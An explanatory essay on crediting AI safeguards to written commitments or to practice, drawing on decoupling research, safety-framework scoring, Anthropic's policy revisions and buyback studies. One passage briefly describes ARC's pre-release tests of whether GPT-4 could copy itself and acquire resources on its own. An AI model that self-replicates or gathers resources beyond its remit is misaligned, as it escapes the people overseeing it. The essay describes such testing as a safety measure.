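# Paper commitments versus implemented practice when crediting AI safeguards

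## What adopted texts, practices and credit are

An AI safeguard is anything an organization does to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, such as testing a model before release or reporting dangerous incidents to a regulator. Governments and companies write safeguards down in laws, pledges and policies, and people inside organizations carry them out. What is written and what is done often match, but legislatures also pass laws that nobody enforces, and engineers run checks that no public document mentions. Anyone who wants to know who produced a safeguard therefore has to decide whether to look at documents or at practice. That choice affects funding, because a foundation that traces safeguards to laws will pay people to draft laws, while one that traces them to engineering teams will spend its money elsewhere.

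New AI models can be tested for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, before the public can use them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other institutions, calls such tests "dangerous capability evaluations". Someone who looks for their origin in adopted texts will find President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in a system. They will also find SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy on testing for severe risks and on what the developer will do at set thresholds. If credit follows these texts, it belongs to the White House and California's government.

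The dates are earlier if credit is based on practice. OpenAI has used outside red teamers, people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks 41 testers by name. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI also gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, which checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. Barnes, in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4*, described ARC as working with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The public account dates from 17 March 2023, months before the executive order, according to METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). The testers had no finished standard to follow. Asked in Asterisk's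 *Crash Testing GPT-4* how evaluators would decide that a model was too dangerous to release, the interviewee said they were still thinking about it as they drafted the standards. If credit is based on practice, it belongs to a fairly small number of people at OpenAI and ARC.

Both readings are partly right. OpenAI and ARC ran their tests before the order existed, so they cannot have been obeying it. But one company's tests in 2023 do not explain why other developers test in 2026, or show whether they would continue if a rival skipped the tests and released sooner. A law can help a safeguard spread and last even if it did little to bring about its invention.

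### The terms

An *adopted text* is a law, pledge or company policy that someone has formally passed, signed or published. Draft bills and a chief executive's remarks in an interview do not count. A policy that has been settled but not released is a borderline case. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August that the Trump administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. A month later, the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials may treat such a document as settled policy, but outsiders cannot compare anyone's conduct with it.

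An *operational practice* is what an organization regularly does, whether or not any text requires it. Outside testing of GPT-4 alone would have been a single event, but OpenAI repeated it for later models, including DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and o1, which makes it a practice. Practices can also depend on things that are neither habit nor law, such as a government's request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a report that the Trump administration had dropped its request that American developers not share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute.

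*Credit* is how much of a safeguard's existence one attributes to an actor. It is a judgment about causes, separate from praise, so a company that tests its models only because it fears lawsuits still gets credit for the testing. Legislators get no credit for a law that changed nothing, even if their intentions were excellent.

### Four cases

Text and practice can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

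| | Practice present | Practice absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Text present** | A developer promises pre-release tests and runs them | A developer promises pre-release tests and skips them |
| **Text absent** | A developer runs tests that it never promised | A developer neither promises tests nor runs them |

Sociologists use the term policy–practice decoupling for cases where an organization adopts a text but does not put it into practice. Decoupling can lead to *false credit*, where an observer who counts documents counts a safeguard that does not exist and credits whoever wrote it down.

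A safeguard that is practiced but not written down is prone to *missed credit*, because an observer who searches for documents finds none and concludes that nobody is doing anything. Even when a text later describes the practice, the observer often dates the safeguard from the text. Someone who traced outside testing of AI models to the 2023 executive order, for example, would be dating it too late.

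In the two remaining combinations, text and practice are either both absent or both present. Where both are absent, there is no safeguard to credit, though such organizations are useful for comparison. Where both are present, the text may not have produced the practice, because the organizations readiest to sign a pledge may be those that already do what they are pledging. Some laws are designed so that practice can shape the text. As Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 leaves frontier companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim about it. New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks. Under such a law, a company's existing habits can become its published policy, which then becomes a legal duty with content that came mostly from the company.

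### Why organizations keep texts and practice apart

The idea of decoupling grew out of research on American public schools in the mid-1970s. According to *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), scholars of school reform had begun to describe organizations as "loosely coupled", meaning that their parts are weakly connected and a change in one need not affect the others. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offered an explanation for this loose coupling.

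They began by asking why organizations have so much formal structure, such as departments, rules and written policies, if it does not control the work. The standard theory held that this structure exists because it coordinates work efficiently, but researchers who observed organizations kept finding rules that staff broke and decisions that nobody implemented.

Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. People in modern societies hold firm beliefs about what a proper organization contains, such as a personnel department or a safety program. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking results, not that they are false. An organization that adopts the expected structures looks competent and finds it easier to raise money and survive, while one that lacks them looks negligent. The example nearest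 to AI safeguards is the No Smoking sign, which organizations need, whether or not anyone enforces it, to avoid charges of negligence and, at the extreme, closure by the state.

The next step in the argument is that these rules cause conflict. Rules that win approval tend to be general, while daily work is particular, so a government-mandated curriculum may not suit a given class. Rules also come from different audiences and contradict one another. An organization could refuse the rules, but it would lose support. If it obeyed them rigidly, it would have to cut itself off from outsiders, who would soon see that it could not cope. If it openly admitted that the rules do not fit the work, it would destroy the legitimacy they were meant to provide. Promising reform would amount to conceding that its present structure is wrong.

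So the organization keeps both the structure and the work but separates them. Managers delegate to professionals and do not supervise them closely. They set goals that nobody can fail to meet. Hospitals, for example, undertake to treat patients, not to cure them. Performance data go missing. Inspection would expose the gap between the structure and the work, so the organization minimizes it or makes it ceremonial. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies often help by accepting credentials at face value, because relationships based on trust are more stable than those based on checking.

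Meyer and Rowan offered propositions rather than data, and they were careful not to call decoupling fraud. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse, since staff who publicly commit to a structure may also work hard behind the scenes to get good results. Later researchers found decoupling in real organizations. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a radical reform at Swedish Rail that management formally carried out but that left daily operations almost unchanged. They also describe a study by Westphal and Zajac of long-term pay plans for chief executives, which found that companies that adopted the plans late, under pressure to conform, were less likely to put them into effect than early adopters.

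Organizations under the same pressure can be expected to publish similar texts but do different things, so similar safety frameworks from AI developers are weak evidence of similar testing.

### From policy and practice to means and ends

Decoupling of this kind depends on a lack of scrutiny, and by the 2010s scrutiny had grown. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that demands for accountability and transparency were pushing organizations to bring practice into line with policy, in areas as different as environmental protection and staff morale. In their view, the common picture of decoupling as a gap between policy and practice obscured *means–ends decoupling*, which had become more prevalent and did more damage. In means–ends decoupling, practice follows the text but does not achieve the text's purpose.

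The two trends are connected. An inspector can usually establish whether an organization performed a step, but possibly nobody knows whether the step does any good, so inspections focus on whether it was performed. Bromley and Powell concluded that organizations that monitor activities with opaque effects develop steadily more complex internal structures, reform themselves constantly, and often divert resources from their core goals.

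Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, point out that organizations do carry out audits and create committees and officers to manage them, yet these units may be only loosely connected to the organization's purpose. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, add that Britain's police adopted part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts. ARC's tests of GPT-4 had a similar weakness. According to OpenAI, ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which was better in some of the areas that had limited earlier versions.

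It is less clear how far the older gap has closed. Bromley and Powell based their case on a review of existing research, and studies of particular organizations give mixed results. When Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some plans were never carried out, and others had become routine but had little bearing on the organization's mission. Brandtner (2021) compared a survey of organizations' management practices with five million words from their websites. Professional staff and outside evaluation kept organizations from exaggerating their practices, but what organizations said still often differed from what they did. Ratings even led organizations to play down practices they had.

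There is also a dispute about whether means–ends decoupling should be called decoupling. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, argue that it differs from policy–practice decoupling and needs a different remedy. A gap between policy and practice lasts as long as observers assume good faith, and it becomes a liability once they start to monitor and punish. A gap between means and ends is a technical failure that occurs because the organization is using the wrong means. They also object that the concept treats ends as fixed, when organizations often discover their goals by seeing what they have the means to do.

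The difference in remedies matters more here than the label, because different people may deserve credit for each remedy. Stricter enforcement can produce more testing, but it can't improve a test that misses the danger. Whoever makes a company run the tests it promised has a claim to credit for the testing, but whoever devised a test that detects the danger may deserve more of the credit for the protection.

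### Causes of a gap

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. They found that firms under identical pressures differed in how their practices departed from their stated policies. The gap was intentional where outsiders knew much less than managers did, and it depended on how managers saw their interests ("faking it"). Where stakeholders wanted incompatible things, the gap was unplanned, and its form depended on how far managers agreed about what was being asked of them ("muddling through").

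Lack of capacity is another cause. Some of the nonprofits that Bromley and colleagues discuss lack the skills to use the management tools funders expect, and a small AI developer could likewise promise tests it has no staff to run. Vague wording is harder to classify because it can leave people unsure whether a gap exists. Meyer and Rowan list ambiguous goals among the devices of decoupling, but drafters also have honest reasons to leave a text open, especially when nobody yet knows which tests work. Ziosi and colleagues include the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. Some gaps are accidental. Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that when the talk around an accepted practice is well established, the practice itself can lapse unintentionally.

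This assumes that the people who wrote the text wanted it followed. Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen (2024) question that assumption in *Do policymakers mean what they say?*, since policymakers may themselves expect only ceremonial adoption. If so, a company that files the required document and changes nothing is doing roughly what the policymakers had in mind, and they deserve little credit for any safeguard that appears later for other reasons.

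Credit depends on causes rather than motives, but the reason for a gap between text and practice is a good guide to what eventually closed it. If a company was faking its commitment, much of the credit probably belongs to the journalist or regulator who exposed it. If it lacked capacity, whoever supplied the staff and money has a strong claim. If the wording was vague, so does whoever gave it a definite meaning. If the gap was accidental, the text itself keeps more of the credit, because the organization was willing to follow it all along and needed only a reminder.

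Even an insincere text can help bring about the practice it promises. Haack and Schoeneborn describe companies that publicly commit to certain values to avoid looking illegitimate and then become "morally entrapped" because critics can hold them to the promise. Practice slowly moves toward the text, a process known as recoupling. An observer would give such a pledge no credit in its first year, but it might deserve a good deal of credit five years later.

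## The case for crediting the adopted text

The possibility of recoupling is one reason to give most of the credit for a safeguard to the legislature or company that adopted the text calling for it. On this view, the adopter has the best claim even if engineers ran similar tests earlier, and even if nobody followed the text at first. People who hold this view can argue that a written commitment has effects that a habit lacks, without believing that organizations keep their word.

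An adopted text leaves evidence. It has a date, a signatory and fixed wording, so people who disagree about what an organization promised can look it up. Practices seldom have such a clear beginning, and outsiders know when ARC tested GPT-4 only because ARC and OpenAI wrote about it. Fixed wording also makes changes visible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, points out that once a company has stated the most risk it will accept, outsiders can see if it later relaxes the limit. Researchers can also score conduct against a promise, as they have with the pledges that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

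A written commitment also constrains later managers. To drop a test it requires, they must break the rule or change it, and changing it usually takes other people's consent. At Anthropic, for example, the board of directors approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is consulted. A manager can drop an unwritten test without telling anyone, and such a test may end simply because the person who cared about it has left.

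Finally, a text gives people grounds for complaint. For example, Anthropic has promised its staff a way to report noncompliance with the policy anonymously. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. In both cases, the person complaining has to show only that the company did not do what it promised, which is much easier than showing that its conduct was dangerous, especially when experts disagree about the danger.

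### How talk can become action

These arguments treat the text as a tool for outsiders and successors. Another argument is that stating a goal can change the organization that states it. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, who study organizational communication, made this case in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013). Companies often describe themselves as better than they are when they talk about corporate social responsibility (CSR). The three researchers argued that such gaps between words and action are not necessarily bad and can stimulate improvement.

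Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, define *aspirational talk* as an organization's descriptions of itself "to which current practices cannot yet live up". They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that some utterances are acts in themselves. Someone who makes a promise has already acted, whether or not they keep it. Austin called this the illocutionary act and distinguished it from the perlocutionary effect, which is the effect of the words on the people who hear them. A company can announce a new sustainability policy in a moment, but the announcement's effects depend on what employees, customers and critics do with it over the following years.

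Christensen and colleagues describe how pressure to act can build up. People inside the organization first explore ideas, and nobody expects results. Managers then formulate a goal, often in vague terms because these win support from people who would disagree about the details. Listeners may still treat the statement as a promise, and the organization feels committed because it can foresee being held responsible. The oil company BP, for instance, adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" and then faced parodies and more pressure to phase out fossil fuels. But if action never follows, the people who took the words seriously become disillusioned.

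The organization theorist Nils Brunsson drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that talk often compensates for action, so an organization can set up a council for gender equality, reassure everyone, and then postpone doing anything about it. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, accept that this happens but object that Brunsson focuses too much on the short term and plays down the chance that talk will drive action over time. Their own scheme also allows for his cases, since aspiration is only one of the four forms of hypocrisy they distinguish, along with deferment, evasion and re-narration.

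This dispute is about how often each outcome occurs, and the articles cannot settle it because they are mostly conceptual. Some evidence comes from the researcher Lisa Koep's interviews with CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States. According to Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this* summary, she found that public statements triggered action inside companies, and one executive called them a "commitment device". But her interviewees work on such statements for a living, so they have reason to think the statements matter. According to *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), tensions grow and employees disengage if managers keep using rhetoric meant to persuade themselves. Improvement requires a move to "agonistic rhetoric", which leaves room for open disagreement.

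The clearest example of talk becoming action is in *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010), a long-term qualitative study of a government agency in a post-Communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a policy of allocating its budget by formula. Its leaders, who had made their careers under the old system, disliked the policy and kept dividing the money at their own discretion. But to make the formula look credible, they hired specialists who could do the calculations. The specialists believed in the policy, and as they grew in number and influence, the agency began to allocate money by formula.

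The recoupling came from a change in personnel that the ritual itself had made necessary. Credit is separate from praise, so the old leaders deserve some credit even though they never meant the policy to work. The specialists also deserve a good deal of credit, because the formula would have stayed on paper if nobody had been committed to it. A single agency cannot show how often rituals end this way. But the case suggests that a safety framework is more likely to bring in staff who take it seriously if it obliges a developer to employ people to run tests and write reports than if it only obliges the developer to publish a document.

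### Scoring the text alone

Anyone who credits texts needs a way to compare them, and the SaferAI study is a detailed attempt at one. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and how it governs the whole process, and these four areas count equally. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Saying that the company "will" do something scores higher than saying that it "may".

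Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the youth of the field, since the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54% by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by copying what its peers had already published. The gap between ceiling and median was widest for governance, at 75% versus 20%. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies would not need to invent them.

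The peer ceiling shows what companies have been willing to write, which may be more than they can do. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious documents easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

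SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, drew on everything the companies made public. The later study left out research papers and model cards (the documents developers publish about individual models). Stelling and colleagues gave three reasons. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a paper may describe something done once. Larger companies publish more and would have an advantage if everything counted. Model cards also vary in detail, even within one company.

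Stelling and colleagues illustrate the first problem with open-ended red-teaming that Anthropic described in 2022, in which testers looked for harms of any kind instead of working through a fixed list. They were unsure whether to credit a practice missing from the company's current framework, because the research might have been an experiment that Anthropic later dropped. Their caution is reasonable, since something done once is not an operational practice. But leaving a practice out of a framework does not show that it has stopped. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for unknown risks, although at least one had shown that it knew how. Later test reports, or asking the red team, would provide better evidence than the framework's wording.

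The choice of evidence also affects the rankings. The SaferAI study, which rated the companies' frameworks, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers on a wider range of evidence, including safety research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta did better in the SaferAI study because its framework contains more explicit commitments to model how harm could occur and to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A difference of one percentage point means little when the scores depend on judgment, but the fifteen-point gap is harder to dismiss. A reader who saw only the frameworks would think the two companies were about equally careful.

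Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate a company that does good work but documents little of it, or overrate one that makes detailed promises but does not keep them. As an example of poor follow-through, they cite xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. They write that outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart without independent audits. The method also measures whether a company promises a process, not how good the process is, so a company can score well for setting a threshold that is too high to catch anything.

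They defend the method by saying that their criteria cover things companies ought to document publicly, so a low score reveals a fault. That is a sound reason to grade documents, but it doesn't establish who produced a safeguard, because a company may be at fault for failing to document a test and still have produced the safeguard.

### Promises that changed

The most serious difficulty for this view is that whoever adopted a text can often rewrite it. If a company can withdraw a promise just when it becomes expensive to keep, the promise does not bind the company's future leaders very tightly, and critics lose the wording they were relying on. The Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test because Anthropic has maintained it for years, revised it often and explained the revisions.

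Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was built on if-then commitments, which required the company to apply a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The policy called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left the higher levels largely open. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable.

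Anthropic says the policy changed how the company worked. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the policy would compel staff to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed classifiers, programs that screen what users type and what the model produces, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It also reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's first version, and that some companies built similar classifiers.

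This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, but the claim about classifiers gives a specific requirement, a safeguard built to meet it and a date. It doesn't include a comparison with what the company would have done without the policy. Other companies may have adopted classifiers because the policy influenced them, as Anthropic believes, or because any developer with a sufficiently capable model would have wanted them.

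Anthropic also disclosed shortfalls when it released version 2.0 in October 2024. It said it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to its provisional tests. In some evaluations, it had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They were small, but they support the case for crediting texts, because the delay could be identified only against a written deadline.

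Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but not "hard commitments". In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

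Anthropic gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, since its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but this did not prove they were dangerous. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards expected at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

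The earlier promise had been weaker than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues found a clause in version 2.2 under which Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was already creating similar risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 therefore extended an existing exception. Revisions have also become more frequent. Thirteen months passed between versions 1.0 and 2.0, while the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four updates to version 3.0 between April and July 2026.

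Other companies changed their texts with less explanation. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds. Because they had appeared only in a draft, xAI could say that it had never adopted them. This does not prove that Grok 4's results prompted the change, but dropping the thresholds removed the standard outsiders could have used to judge the model. Stelling and colleagues recorded other changes at xAI and at Google DeepMind, which revised its framework during their study.

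| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing | Commits to external red-team tests of its safeguards | Says it "may" give outside red teams unredacted publications |
| xAI, law enforcement | Commits to notify immediately | Says it "may notify" |
| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | Gives doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of the threshold | Refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
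| Google DeepMind, who reviews decisions | Names three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Sabina Nong, who led the evidence collection, told Krishan (2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*) that Anthropic would now consider such pauses only if its competitors did the same, that OpenAI had attached similar conditions, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their pledges entirely.

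The same reviewers gave Anthropic a B-minus for its safety framework, the best grade in that category, and advised it to reverse the change to its pause commitment. These judgments are compatible because a framework can be weaker than its previous version and still be more detailed than any other company's. But a grade for the current text doesn't show whether the framework has become stronger or weaker. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on AI, also concluded that leaders' public statements are an unreliable guide to safety practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

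### Whether credit lapses with the promise

Defenders of revision say it is how companies learn. Anthropic describes its policy as a "living document" that it always intended to change as models improved. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would work, and a company that kept a bad threshold for consistency would be putting its reputation ahead of safety. Stelling and colleagues accept part of this. They say flexibility helps when a company uses a framework to guide internal learning, but is a weakness when outsiders use the framework to hold the company to account. They found that current frameworks are better suited to internal learning. They also credit Anthropic with explaining version 3.0 at length, in contrast to revisions made without clear justification.

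The defense works better for some of Anthropic's reasons than for others. A company that discovers a threshold is ambiguous has learned something about how to measure risk, which justifies a better threshold. If it discovers that governments and competitors have not followed, it has learned about the disadvantages of keeping its promise. That may be a good reason to change course, but it is also when the promise was supposed to matter, since a company hardly needs one to do what its rivals are doing anyway. A published explanation helps outsiders tell these reasons apart, but it does not restore the constraint.

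The damage a revision does to the case for crediting texts therefore depends on who can make it. A company's leaders can replace its policy themselves, whereas a law generally stays in force until a legislature amends it or a court strikes it down, so the claim that texts bind the successors of those who adopted them is stronger for laws than for pledges.

Withdrawing a commitment does not undo its earlier effects. If Anthropic built its classifiers to comply with the 2023 policy, the people who adopted that policy still deserve credit for them, regardless of what changed in 2026. The pause commitment may deserve some of that credit, although Anthropic never reported a pause under it, because staff who believed that a model could not launch without safeguards had a strong reason to finish them. The policy may also have had lasting effects outside the company. Anthropic says that the principles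 behind such frameworks informed SB 53 and similar laws, which will stay in place even if one company revises its own policy.

A pause that no company ever made is not a safeguard. A pledge withdrawn in February 2026 cannot explain protections that a developer begins to build after that date, and it can only partly explain why older protections are still running. Anthropic says it has kept improving its ASL-3 safeguards since introducing them. If it continues without the threat of a pause, some of the credit must go to whatever keeps the work going, which could be newer commitments, legal duties, customers' expectations or the habits of the people who maintain the classifiers.

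## The case for crediting operational change

People who credit practice give most of the credit for a safeguard to whoever changed what the organization does, such as the workers who maintain the classifiers. A safeguard protects nobody until it runs. If a developer withdrew its testing policy but kept testing, the public would be as safe the next day as before, whereas if it stopped testing, the protection would be gone even if the policy stayed in place.

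This comparison shows that protection depends on practice, but it doesn't rule out that a text caused the practice. Defenders of the view therefore add that a policy is easier to publish than to carry out. Publishing one requires drafting and approval, while running a test requires staff, computing time and sometimes a delayed release. They conclude that organizations will adopt more policies than they carry out, so an observer who credits every policy will often credit organizations that changed nothing.

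Proponents of crediting operational change also worry about incentives. If investors, foundations and journalists reward announcements, organizations have more reason to announce safeguards but no more reason to run them. This argument is about the consequences of crediting written commitments, so it can't establish who caused a particular safeguard. But it suggests that announcements become worse evidence over time, because they reveal less about an organization as the rewards for making them grow.

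### Announcements that investors rewarded

The best evidence that announcements earn undeserved credit comes from corporate finance, where both the promise and the follow-through are recorded in figures. In the 1980s, large shareholders were pressing American companies to control their executives. One popular response was the long-term incentive plan, which pays a chief executive for meeting performance goals over three to six years. Executives had reason to dislike these plans, which made their pay less certain.

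In 1994, the management researchers James Westphal and Edward Zajac published *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, a study of 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades. They found that many companies adopted these plans and then made little or no use of them, especially where the chief executive was powerful or the company had been performing poorly.

Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, then examined what companies gained from plans they did not use. The 408 companies in their sample adopted 197 plans between 1985 and 1991. They counted a plan as implemented if the company announced any awards under it, and 102 plans failed even this lenient test. Delay does not explain these failures, because every company that made awards did so in the year it adopted its plan.

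To measure the market's reaction, they compared each company's share return with that of a portfolio of similarly risky companies. They also noted whether the company had explained its plan as a way to align the chief executive's interests with shareholders', as about half did.

| Average return above the comparison portfolio | Plans used | Plans not used |
|---|---|---|
| All plans, two days around the announcement | 1.85% | 2.13% |
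| All plans, about a year | 1.59% | 1.96% |
| Plans with the shareholder explanation, about a year | 2.31% | 2.53% |
| Plans without it, about a year | 0.98% | 0.91% |

Investors rewarded unused plans as much as implemented ones, and the explanation for a plan mattered more than whether anyone received an award under it. The gains lasted for a year, so traders did not quickly correct them.

The unused plans seem to have held back other reforms too. Shareholder groups wanted companies to stop letting one person serve as both chief executive and board chair. Westphal and Zajac estimated that a company that had adopted an unused plan in the previous three years had less than half the odds of separating the two jobs in a given year. It was also less likely to increase the share of outside directors on its board. If the same thing happens with AI, an empty safety policy could do harm because critics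 would stop asking for something better.

### How the habit spread

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied share buybacks, in which a company returns cash to shareholders by buying its own stock. The board approves a plan that sets how many shares to buy but usually not when. The 412 companies they studied adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. The researchers measured implementation by dividing the number of shares a company bought each year by the number it could still buy under the plan, and the average was 9%.

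Companies with powerful chief executives bought less. The researchers judged a chief executive's power by how long he or she had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined later, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned.

The habit also seems to have spread between companies through directors who sat on several boards. A company bought fewer shares if its directors also served at companies that had not completed their own buybacks. The same was true if those other companies had instead left incentive plans unused, which suggests that directors had learned a general technique for satisfying shareholders. A company's own history of unused incentive plans had a similar effect, and all these patterns were stronger under a powerful chief executive. The effects are considerable relative to the 9% average. A company linked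 to others that had bought nothing purchased about two percentage points less per year than one linked to companies that had bought everything they announced.

Westphal and Zajac report that in separate work they found no sign that the market had started to discount buyback announcements as evidence of unfinished buybacks built up. Companies in which large institutional investors held more stock completed less of their buybacks.

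The buyback results can be read in other ways. A buyback plan permits managers to buy shares, but "there is no requirement that these buybacks ever be completed," as finance researcher David Ikenberry told the University of Illinois News Bureau. A study of more than 7,600 programs found that financially distressed companies were less likely to follow through, which could mean they were bluffing or ran out of money. Baker, Veit and Powell point out in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that it is illegal to announce a larger buyback than the company expects to make, although the usual rise in the share price gives managers a reason to do so.

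A later study, summarized by the CFA Institute (2016), found that companies that announced a buyback but bought no shares had higher returns around the announcement than those that did buy. The researchers concluded that speculators had noticed the shares were underpriced and bid them up. If so, the announcement helped correct the price before the company bought any shares, and investors were not fooled. This is a problem for crediting only practice, because some texts have an effect just by being read. The explanation is less convincing for the incentive plans, since a plan that never makes an award can't give an executive much reason to work toward its goals.

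The gap between announced and completed share buybacks may also have narrowed. From 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to disclose their buybacks every quarter. According to CXO Advisory, Michael Simkovic followed 365 buybacks announced that year and found that companies completed a substantially larger share of them than in two studies of earlier periods. Other things had also changed, so the rule may not explain the whole increase. If the rule did help, then a written requirement changed what companies did by making their practice visible.

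### From a decision to a working program

Promises can fail even when they are widely supported. *Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, examines a federal program to create jobs in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration announced that it would spend about $23 million there on public works and business loans. Local leaders broadly supported the program, but years later it had built little and created few jobs.

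Pressman and Wildavsky looked for the cause in ordinary procedure. They counted 30 points at which people had to make a decision before the program could go ahead. Several people often had to agree at the same point, so the program needed about 70 agreements, or "clearances", in all.

If a program needs *n* independent clearances and each has the same probability *p*, its chance of getting all of them is *pⁿ*. When each clearance is 95% likely, a program that needs 14 has about a 49% chance of getting them all, and one that needs 70 has less than a 3% chance. Even when each clearance is 99% likely, a program that needs 70 has only about an even chance.

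A safety test inside an AI company could face similar obstacles. Someone has to fund it, staff it, get early access to the model and persuade the people in charge of the release to wait for the results. A chief executive who signs a testing policy settles one of these matters and may make the others easier. Whoever settles the rest does much of the work, and defenders of practice can reasonably argue that this person's share of the credit should reflect that.

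The arithmetic is too pessimistic if people can ask again. Suppose everyone who refuses gets a second request and is again 95% likely to agree. The chance of failure at each step falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of getting through all 14 steps rises to about 97%. Real refusals are seldom independent, since someone who objects once will often object again for the same reason. Still, a program's success can depend heavily on someone who keeps asking.

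In Pressman and Wildavsky's model, every clearance is necessary, including the first, which is adopting the text. If any clearance has no chance, the product of the probabilities is zero. Their argument therefore supports giving implementers more credit than they usually get, but not all the credit.

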